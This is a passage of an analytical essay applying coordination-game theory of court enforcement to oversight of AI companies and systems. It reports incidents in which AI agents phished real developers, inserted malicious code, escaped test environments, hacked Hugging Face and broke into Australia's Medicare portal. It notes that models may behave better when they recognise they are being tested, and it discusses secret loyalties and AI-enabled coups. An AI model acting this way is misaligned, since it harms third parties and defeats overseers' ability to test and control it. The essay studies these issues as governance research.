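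Millions of Americans also protested. The largest demonstrations of 2025, held in June and October under the slogan "No Kings", took place on dates that organisers had picked in advance, not in response to a ruling. Disrespect for courts was one of many complaints, alongside immigration raids and cuts to public services. Opponents of the administration could see from the protests how numerous they were, but learned little about whether its supporters would ever join them.

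In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. This does not show that voters punished defiance of the courts, because the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War, and voters also cared about prices, immigration and other issues. Even a voter appalled by the treatment of Abrego Garcia might have voted against the administration if no court had ruled on his case.

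Researchers could get better evidence by asking former Trump voters what they knew about particular rulings before asking how they voted, or by comparing Republican candidates who defended disobeying rulings with similar candidates who criticised it. The result does show that an administration often accused of ignoring judges was still vulnerable at the polls.

The election may matter more for what officials expect. From January 2027 the new majorities can demand documents, question officials under oath and attach conditions to their agencies' funding. Although removing a president still requires two-thirds of the Senate, an ICE manager deciding whether to meet a judge's deadline now has to consider hostile congressional hearings, which pardons cannot prevent.

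### South Korea removes a president

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none. Yoon had appointed one of the judges and his party had nominated another, which made it harder for his supporters to dismiss the ruling as partisan. The court read its decision on live television, so everyone learned the result at the same moment. In a Gallup Korea poll that week, 57 per cent favoured his removal and 37 per cent opposed it. Yet the leaders of his party accepted the ruling, his supporters did not rise up, and he left the official residence a week later.

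Yoon had very little power left to defy the ruling. Parliament had suspended him by impeaching him in December 2024, and an acting president was running the government. The ruling took effect at once and required nothing of him except that he move out. To stay in office, he would have needed soldiers, police officers or ministers to leave a working chain of command and join a president whom the highest court had just dismissed. The ruling may have helped people to accept the outcome, but Yoon's weakness makes this a less clear example of a focal point than it looks.

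Officials and citizens had largely stopped Yoon four months earlier, before any court had ruled. On the night of 3 December, Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Citizens gathered outside and obstructed the soldiers, while legislators climbed fences to reach the chamber and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this quick vote both to the citizens' resistance and to the soldiers and police officers, who had carried out their orders only passively. In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials also hold back when they expect their colleagues to do so.

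The events of January fit the model even better. A Seoul court had issued a warrant for Yoon's arrest, and on 3 January presidential guards and soldiers formed a human wall that kept investigators out of his residence. The investigators warned the guards that anyone who obstructed a second attempt could face prosecution and lose pension rights. They also said that nobody would be punished for disobeying an unlawful order to resist. The head of the guards resigned. On 15 January most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators arrested Yoon.

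The president, the guards and the legal question were almost the same on both days, so the threat of punishment and each guard's changing view of his colleagues are likely causes of the difference. But the police also sent about 3,000 officers the second time, which made resistance look hopeless.

Some of Yoon's supporters refused to accept court decisions. On 19 January a crowd stormed the Seoul court that had just extended his detention, smashing windows and searching for the judge. In April they had another way to respond, because the constitution required a new presidential election within sixty days. The candidate of Yoon's party lost in June but won 41 per cent of the vote. This matches Mittal and Weingast's argument that people accept defeat more easily when it does not threaten everything they care about.

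In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and his former defence minister to thirty years. Officials who receive a similar order in future will know that people who gave and obeyed this one were sentenced to prison.

### Other reasons to obey

| | Israel, 2026 | United States, 2025–26 | South Korea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How united the judges were | Three to none in June; partly split in September | From no noted dissent to a divided court | Eight to none |
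| What the ruler needed | Officials and investors to ignore the regulator | Immigration officers and government lawyers to keep going | Guards and soldiers to side with a suspended president |
| Who acted | The regulator, then voters | Plaintiffs, individual judges, protesters, then voters | Citizens, legislators and passive soldiers; later, guards |
| Position in December 2026 | Sale approved; new government awaiting parliament's vote | Opposition about to take over Congress | An elected successor in office |
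| Account that fits better | Officials | Officials, on thin evidence | Both in December 2024, officials in January 2025 |

The last row depends on what people did, not on whether the ruler obeyed, because almost any explanation could account for obedience. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Trump could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs. Two of the justices he had appointed joined the majority. He denounced the decision, but his administration stopped collecting those tariffs within days. He may have feared the public, or expected customs officials to refuse to collect them. But importers were also ready to sue for every dollar collected after the ruling, and another law allowed him to impose new tariffs the same day. A ruler's obedience is weak evidence of a court's power when he can obey and still get much of what he wants.

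The Israeli government's restraint in the Shin Bet case is just as ambiguous. The threatened strike may have deterred it from defying the court, but it could also get rid of Bar by waiting, since the court had promised a hearing within about three weeks and Bar announced in April that he would leave in June. The case for deterrence would be stronger if ministers had planned to disobey and changed their minds after the unions spoke, but evidence of that would probably appear only in cabinet minutes or memoirs.

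Comparing countries can also mislead. Dragu and Polborn point out that governments do not necessarily obey more often where officials face harsher penalties. Officials in a country with mild penalties may all expect one another to drag their feet, while officials in a country with severe penalties may all expect one another to work hard. The first government would then obey the law more, and a researcher comparing the two might conclude that penalties do not work. Researchers can avoid this mistake by studying episodes in which the same officials face the same kind of order twice, as the South Korean guards did in January 2025, but such episodes are rare.

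## How audiences responded to verdicts on AI companies and systems, 2023–2026

AI companies have also clashed with people who judge them, few of whom have a court's authority. Here the ruler is the company or its AI system. An "overseer" is a person or body charged with judging the ruler, and a "verdict" is the overseer's finding that the ruler has or has not overstepped a limit. The audience is the people who could together withdraw something the company needs, such as its staff, customers and investors, or a government that lets it operate. In the clearest case of joint action so far, the audience sided with the ruler against the overseer.

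### OpenAI's staff and its board

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November four of the six directors did so. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples, so nobody outside the board could check whether this was true.

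Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. On the night of 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

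Unlike a court, the board could carry out its own verdict, but it could not run the company without the staff. As in the two-group game, employees' decisions to join depended partly on what they risked by challenging the board and what success would restore, and both gave them reason to sign the letter. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left, so they would have lost little if the threat had failed. They were also expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that deal in doubt. As the list of names grew, each employee could see how many others were ready to go.

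The directors' silence probably hurt them too. One of them, Helen Toner, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. The law firm WilmerHale, whose review OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Some employees might have hesitated to sign if they had heard Toner's account in time, though they would have had the same financial reasons to want Altman back.

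### A finding that Anthropic accepted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models but can't fine a company or stop a release. In the summer of 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Record, Anthropic's agent invented online identities, sent phishing emails to real developers and inserted malicious code into a real software project.

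Anthropic had an obvious defence in the design of the test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet, switched off their cyber safeguards and not told them to stay offline. It was also unsure how far the agents had believed the scenario was fictional. Anthropic's first statement, in August, called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, which shifted some of the attention to the test.

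The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This weakened the explanation that the model had mistaken reality for a game. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

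Anthropic's acceptance of the finding mattered because the public did not have to choose between two accounts of the facts, as Poles did when their government disputed whether twelve judges could give a valid ruling. But accepting it required little of Anthropic. The institute had imposed no penalty and ordered no pause, so nobody learned whether the company would have given up anything valuable, or whether its customers would have left if it had refused. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also wrote more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for training them to behave better.

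### What companies report about themselves

Much of what the public knows about misbehaving AI agents comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A later assessment covered four incidents. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

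OpenAI had revealed a more serious incident that month. A swarm of its agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. A company's own disclosure can therefore lead to an outside verdict and a promise of more scrutiny, but in this case the evaluators depended on the company for access.

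A company can also pass a verdict on its own product before release. In September OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in the company's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. That decision had a larger immediate effect than the British institute's finding, and no audience had to enforce it. The journalist Jasper Jackson approved of the decision but argued that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. The same discretion lets a company decide to release its next model.

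In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. At first, only OpenAI knew about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

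| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |

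The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The government was therefore responsible for part of the delay, but OpenAI was responsible for far more. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

David Law's comparison of a court to a fire alarm depends on the victims of a transgression knowing about it and being able to bring a case. Here the victim learned of the break-in from OpenAI, whose agent had done it, and OpenAI discovered it only by going back over billions of evaluation and training runs. For almost three months, no Australian overseer, however independent or respected, could have given a verdict.

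The government reacted quickly once it knew about the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed. He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). He was objecting both to the break-in to a government system and to the delay in telling the victim. The public can judge the delay more easily, because that only requires comparing dates.

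The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach also gave new momentum to its plan to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Ministers and agencies acted, while patients and voters had little to do, so the case is a better example of a state defending itself than of citizens enforcing a rule. The documents also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Whoever announces an incident first has a good chance of influencing how people understand it.

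More than 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have since called for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Compulsory reporting would shorten delays like OpenAI's only if companies also had to search for incidents, because they can't report breaches they haven't noticed.

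### Employees who shared the warning but stayed

AI researchers are an audience that a company can't easily ignore, as OpenAI's board discovered. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the automation of AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the petition to OpenAI's security incident.

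The petition showed each signatory that many colleagues had the same concern, but signing it was not resistance. Employees risked little by signing, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed too. The signatories did not accuse any company of a transgression or threaten to withhold their work. They argued that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. Common knowledge could help if every company would slow down provided the others did. But if each would rather race whatever the others did, they would be in the position of Weingast's beneficiary in a single round, and would still race after learning of one another's worries.

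In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Earlier researchers had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that it might be racing towards catastrophe, as *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported. Another safety researcher, Benton, had left two weeks before and explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was joining METR. A move like his strengthens an overseer even if nobody follows, whereas a resignation meant as a punishment works only if others join in.

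Bengio asked for resignations on a larger scale. He had no official role in judging the companies, but their researchers, some of whom he had trained, respected him greatly. On 23 September he had said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human committed them. On 8 October Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers directly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He offered organisations like LawZero as an alternative. LawZero is his own non-profit, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

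An employee who quits alone gives up pay, access to unreleased models and any influence over them, and the company can hire a replacement. Several hundred employees who quit together would be harder to replace. The 2023 letter let OpenAI's employees see how many others would leave before anyone had to resign. Bengio set no date or number of people at which readers would quit together, so each had to decide alone. His standard, that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, also didn't identify a particular day when a company had violated it.

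Even a mass departure might not have the effect Bengio wanted. A company that lost only its safety staff could keep training models, at least until customers or regulators objected, and it would have fewer employees likely to notice a problem. His appeal would put more pressure on the companies if it also persuaded the researchers who make the models more capable.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

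A week before Bengio's appeal, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details publicly.

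The three gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. Wang said it had cited her access to an executive's email, access she had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believed they had been fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang called on employees to take a stand and warned that anyone who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why".

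In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety committees that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to share the letter widely inside the company and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, both of which would have helped those colleagues coordinate. They also noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition.

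By early December, no joint refusal like the one in 2023 appears to have followed. The company's explanation was too vague for staff to tell whether it had punished misconduct or dissent, so the lack of a refusal does not show that they sided with the company. Ingham's point about ambiguous acts applies here. An employee who saw colleagues keep quiet could not know whether they believed the company, were afraid or did not care, and might then expect less support from them in a clearer case.

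OpenAI said about as little in October 2026 as its board had said in November 2023, yet only the board had to reverse its decision. What the staff had at stake explains this better than how much they were told. In 2023, keeping quiet put their share sale at risk, and Microsoft had promised them jobs if they protested. In 2026, protesting on behalf of three colleagues could have ended their own careers at the company. OpenAI had also grown to several thousand people, so several hundred worried employees were a much smaller part of the staff.

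| Case | Who judged, and by what line | Who heard | Who acted together | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Directors: candour with the board | Everyone at once | Over 700 staff, against the verdict | Altman returned and most of the directors left |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | A government institute: no attacks on real people | Developers, officials and news readers | No group of customers or staff | Anthropic accepted the finding |
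| Medicare breach, 2026 | The prime minister, after OpenAI's disclosure: no break-ins, prompt notice | Australians and the UN | Government agencies | A taskforce, a review and plans for a law |
| Bengio's call, 2026 | An outside scientist: no risk of catastrophe | AI researchers | No known group | No known change of company policy |
| OpenAI's dismissals, 2026 | The company, judging its staff: handling of information | Staff, then the public | No known group | Three researchers lost their jobs |

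### Whether people stop listening after nineteen reports

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company was working through old records, but a new batch every few weeks could have made readers think the agents were getting worse. The number of reports also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. If the public punishes companies by the number of incidents they admit, a company that searches less will look safer.

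*Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) describes an experiment in which 607 American adults received text messages with headlines about companies' wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics firm harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the acts they had already read about as less unethical than new ones. Repetition also made invented headlines seem truer. More reports of AI agents breaking into computers could likewise leave people more convinced that it happens and less angry about it. But the participants reread the same headlines, whereas OpenAI's cases were separate events, and a new victim may revive people's anger.

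Events in 2026 do not suggest that early reports had exhausted the public's interest. Two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the subject, described a surge of attention in its September newsletter, *AISN #81*. That month the UN Security Council heard Bengio, Altman and Amodei speak about AI incidents. However, the surge followed Coxon's resignation, which gave reporters a personal story, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to another technical report. Similarly, a prime minister publicised the Medicare breach. To measure whether attention fades, researchers would need to compare coverage of similarly serious incidents disclosed at different times, because a break-in at a public health system will attract notice whenever it is disclosed.

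Repetition may also make coordination harder, an effect that polls of individual opinion would not detect. Nineteen similar incidents, like the crossroads on Schelling's map, give an audience many possible occasions to act but no reason to expect others to choose the same one.

### Party loyalties and the 2026 elections

Americans were less divided by party over AI than over the courts, at least before the incidents of 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and was 50 per cent in 2025. The 2025 share was nearly the same among Republicans (50 per cent) and Democrats (51 per cent). In a Gallup survey that year, 80 per cent of Americans, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even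 if these slowed development.

The parties differed more over whom to trust to act. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican was president at the time, so these figures may reverse under a Democrat. An overseer inside the federal government could therefore be seen as partisan, even though voters in both parties worry about AI. Americans might then divide over its verdicts as they do over district judges' rulings, with supporters of the party out of power doubting the overseer most.

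WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the November 2026 elections. They talked about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those that favoured safety did well. This is weak evidence of what voters wanted, because when one party wins by a wide margin, a group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it backed.

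Voters could judge the issues that did reach them from their own experience. Someone whose electricity bill has risen does not need an overseer to point out the harm, and can vote against a local data centre without knowing what the neighbours will do. An AI agent that breaks into a distant server does most voters no visible harm. They may never hear of the break-in unless there is a verdict, and even then they may not consider it important enough to affect their vote.

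## Whether an AI overseer's verdict could be enforced in the same way

The ruler in Weingast's game could be a company that develops AI systems or an AI system acting on its own. Either might obey an overseer who cannot punish it, just as a president might obey a court, but only if four conditions hold. The ruler must need something that the audience can withhold. The audience must have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation. The verdict must become common knowledge among the audience, and each member must be better off withholding what the ruler needs if enough others do. The table shows what might satisfy each condition.

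| Condition | The ruler is a developer | The ruler is an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| It needs something the audience can withhold | Staff, customers, investors, chips | Computing power, passwords, money to spend |
| The audience agreed on the line beforehand | A published limit on what companies may build or release | A published limit on what AI systems may do |
| The verdict becomes common knowledge | Customers know that the other customers have read it | Everyone who runs a copy knows that the others have read it |
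| Joining in pays if others join | Leaving together beats staying | Shutting down together beats carrying on |

### When the ruler is a developer

Developers still depend on other people, and a large market can change what a technology company does. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, point out that Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, where regulators have fined it more than €2.5 billion under privacy law. Meta rebuilt its data systems to comply, and Mei and Broyde see no reason to think it did so because it admired European values. But an overseer that can't impose fines by itself, as a European regulator can, needs many customers or employees to act at once.

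Enforcing an AI overseer's verdict may be easier than getting a nation to act, because the audience can be small. Suppose ten large firms each provide a tenth of a developer's revenue, and losing any three would cost the developer more than it gains by crossing a line. A firm considering leaving needs only two of the other nine to leave as well. If it thinks each of them is 10 per cent likely to leave, and they decide independently, the chance that at least two leave is 22.5 per cent, which is above the one-in-six chance that a victim needs in Weingast's game. The firm would need far more confidence in the others if all ten had to leave.

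Professional buyers have lawyers and security staff who read notices about the products they use, so they resemble bond investors more than voters. An overseer could send its verdicts to a published list of recipients, so each firm would know who else had received them.

A small audience may, however, leave outsiders unprotected. Hadfield and Weingast argue that shared rules must benefit everyone whose help is essential to enforcing them, but add in a footnote that the rules need not protect anyone else. If ten banks enforce the limits on a developer, the limits will probably cover leaks of the banks' data but may not cover harm to people who have never bought anything from the developer.

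Developers and governments can publish red lines for AI in advance. The Red Lines campaign, launched on 22 September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. It called for the agreement to build on companies' voluntary commitments so that the same thresholds would apply to every developer of advanced AI.

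In early December 2026, governments looked unlikely to meet that deadline. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 24 November the head of the United Nations was still asking countries to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). Meanwhile, technology executives had signed an accord at the White House to police themselves, which *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026) described as "morally binding".

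Even a voluntary promise can be a focal point, since McAdams's theory does not require penalties. But people must be able to tell when a company has broken it. A promise to avoid unacceptable risks leaves each reader to decide which risks are acceptable. A rule that no AI agent may enter a computer system without the owner's permission is much easier to apply, although people could still argue about whether developers are to blame for break-ins they did not intend.

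Whether a customer gains by joining in depends on what else it can buy. If a rival sells a similar product and hasn't crossed the line, a customer can switch easily, without waiting for the others. If every developer has crossed the line, customers can punish them only by giving up advanced AI. A firm that keeps using it while its competitors stop will gain an advantage, so each firm does better by staying with its supplier whatever the others do. A verdict can't change that, but a government could by making the same rule binding on every firm.

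### When the ruler is an AI system

If one person can switch an AI system off and wants to, nobody needs to coordinate. The coordination problem arises when many organisations run copies of the system, or when the people who control the switch profit from leaving it on.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers how to punish AI agents directly for breaking the law. Authorities could disable or deregister them, bar them from certain activities, confiscate their assets, alter them or destroy them, though such penalties are hard to design in practice. Some of these penalties do not require a state, since a cloud company can cut off computing power and a bank can close an account.

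For the threat to work, the system has to expect the loss and care about it. Almost any long task gives a system a reason to keep its computing power. But a system that expects its operators to replace it next week, whatever it does, has little to lose, like Myerson's leader who expects no more battles. A system may also behave well because its developer trained it to do so after reading earlier verdicts. In that case the developer responded to the audience, and the system may not be weighing the threat at all.

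Nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent should not do. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that instructions to an agent are always incomplete, as contracts and laws are. People manage with incomplete laws because courts and other institutions decide new cases. The essay proposes similar institutions for AI agents. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write general standards and produce examples of how to apply them. An agent unsure about an action could send a question and get an answer while it worked. Communities would decide how to choose the members, much as they now do for judges and juries, and developers would not pick them.

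An AI overseer could announce its verdict to thousands of agents, and the people who run them, at the same moment. However, Hadfield and Weingast warn that joint punishment can tolerate much less uncertainty than an individual can, because each participant must also predict how the others will read the verdict. Suppose ten operators must all shut down their copies of an AI system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of reading an unclear verdict as a finding against it. The chance that all ten read it that way is about 35 per cent.

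An AI system might also affect how people learn of the verdict. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to rely increasingly on AI to select, interpret and personalise their news. If a million people ask AI assistants what has happened and each gets a different summary, they may all learn of the verdict without knowing whether anyone else has, like the citizens who each receive an anonymous letter about a closed newspaper. A system that talks to its users one at a time could also give each a different excuse, much as Myerson's absolute leader deals with each captain separately.

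### What users would have to give up

Most people who use an AI product benefit from it, so when it harms somebody else, they are in the beneficiary's position. The formula given with Weingast's game for how patient a beneficiary must be used a share of 1, a loss of 1 from mounting a challenge, and a later loss of 6. AI could change these numbers for the worse.

| What the beneficiary expects | Share | Later loss per round | Lowest discount factor at which it resists |
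|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 1 | 6 | 1/4 (0.25) |
| A more valuable product | 4 | 6 | 5/11 (0.45) |
| Milder harm later | 1 | 1 | 2/3 (0.67) |
| Both changes | 4 | 1 | 5/6 (0.83) |

In Cason and Mui's experiments, the ruler gained only 3 by robbing one citizen and so could not have afforded to pay the other citizen 4. A developer can be more generous because its product creates new wealth. When a firm saves millions by using an AI system, at least part of that gain was not taken from somebody else.

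These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. If a round lasts a year, a discount factor of 5/6 means someone would give up £1 now in return for £1.20 next year, and many people and companies would accept that. But the formula assumes that the harm begins in the next round. If a user with a share of 4 expects to lose 6 a year, starting only in the tenth year, the threshold rises from 0.45 to about 0.82. If the expected loss is only 1 a year, with the same delay, the threshold is about 0.92.

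Users may also doubt that they will ever become victims. Suppose a user who keeps quiet will permanently be either a victim, with a payoff of 2 in each round, or a beneficiary, with a payoff of 12, while resistance would bring 8. The user then gains from resistance in later rounds only if the chance of becoming a victim is above 40 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent when the share was 1. A company whose data an AI agent has just stolen may believe the risk is that high, but a satisfied customer who reads about the theft probably won't.

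But not every user is a beneficiary in this sense. If an AI system starts giving hospitals dangerous advice, all the hospitals that use it are victims, and a verdict can help them act together. The mechanism should therefore protect people best against failures that could happen to any customer, and worst when a product works well for its customers but harms others.

### If the ruler no longer needs people

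All these calculations assume that joint resistance works, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason it may stop working. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and can use that revenue to keep important groups loyal. AI could make other states similarly independent of their citizens by producing most of the wealth, doing the work of officials and running surveillance and weapons.

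This changes the game in a way that patience cannot repair. Let *r* be the chance that joint resistance succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves the beneficiary as badly off in later rounds as acquiescing would. The beneficiary always pays the cost *c* but loses its share *s* only if the resistance succeeds, and its chance of avoiding the later loss *L* is only *r*. It therefore resists if its discount factor is at least

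(*rs* + *c*) / (*rs* + *c* + *rL*).

With the original numbers, this is 0.25 when resistance always works, 0.65 when it works one time in ten, and 0.94 when it works one time in a hundred. If resistance never works, the expression equals 1, and nobody resists because any discount factor is below 1. Victims give up as well, because even a victim who is certain of the others' support needs *r* to be above one in six.

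A ruler in that position could also stop caring whether its rules were fair. Hadfield and Weingast note that an authority able to enforce anything it liked would not need the stable and impartial rules that win ordinary people's help.

Kulveit and colleagues are also sceptical of some obvious remedies. If a government taxed AI companies and shared the money among people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government for their income, but the government would not depend on their taxes. It could then threaten to stop the payments, which in the game would raise the cost of a challenge. A country that kept its officials and soldiers human to protect liberty might also fall behind rivals that used AI instead.

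Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied similar reasoning to sudden seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who stage a coup have always needed others to carry it out. AI could remove this need if the systems that replace soldiers and officials are loyal to one leader. A developer or an insider could also build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else believes to be neutral, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself. Somebody would have to design AI guards to weigh a court's warrant against their orders, as the South Korean guards who stood aside in January 2025 could.

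### How far the replies help

This change is far from complete, since developers still need people to build data centres, generate electricity and buy their products, and governments still need soldiers. But the audience could lose its power gradually. As AI does more of a developer's programming and research, a staff walkout will disrupt the developer's work less, even if it still needs customers. People who want to agree on limits therefore have reason to do so while they can still defend them.

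Progress in AI, though fast so far, may also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming that AI will keep advancing steadily while people gradually lose power. If AI damages the economies and institutions that support it, its own development could slow. That would give people more time, though perhaps as the result of a disaster.

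Mei and Broyde argue that people should have a legal right to refuse AI systems that impose moral assumptions on them, even before any harm has occurred. They draw on early modern Protestant ideas about covenants and lawful resistance. They also argue that tenants' councils, tribal governments and similar bodies should be able to accept or reject such systems within their own areas.

This argument is about who has the authority to refuse and does not rest on a coordination game, but rights like these would help in one. A council that decides for 500 tenants replaces 500 uncertain decisions with one, and legal protection reduces what people lose by refusing. If a victim lost 1/2 instead of 1 by challenging the ruler, they would need only a one-in-twelve chance of support instead of one in six. These rights help only while somebody enforces them and the ruler still needs the people who refuse.

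Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write rules against assisting coups into the specifications for their AI systems and check the systems for secret loyalties. If AI systems replace officials, they could then in principle refuse unlawful orders, as those officials might have done.

### Could AI systems belong to the audience?

Hadfield and colleagues think AI agents will have to take part in punishing rule-breakers. They imagine an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer and learns that a lower court has found one guilty of not paying taxes. Human buyers might refuse to deal with that supplier. If AI agents replace the buyers and consider only price and quality, suppliers have less reason to obey the law. The agents would therefore need to notice what their community condemns and act on it, even at some cost to the retailer.

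The essay distinguishes two qualities such an agent might have. A normatively competent agent can predict which acts its community will punish and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. A normatively compliant one keeps to the rules even when punishment is unlikely. An agent that is competent but not compliant behaves like Weingast's ruler, who respects a limit only when others would defend it. Such an agent would join a boycott if staying out would bring punishment, but others could not rely on it to start one.

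Agents also have to know whose verdicts count. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes a component that lets AI agents learn which institution is authoritative. This is relevant to the circular problem described earlier, in which each group follows a court only if it expects the others to.

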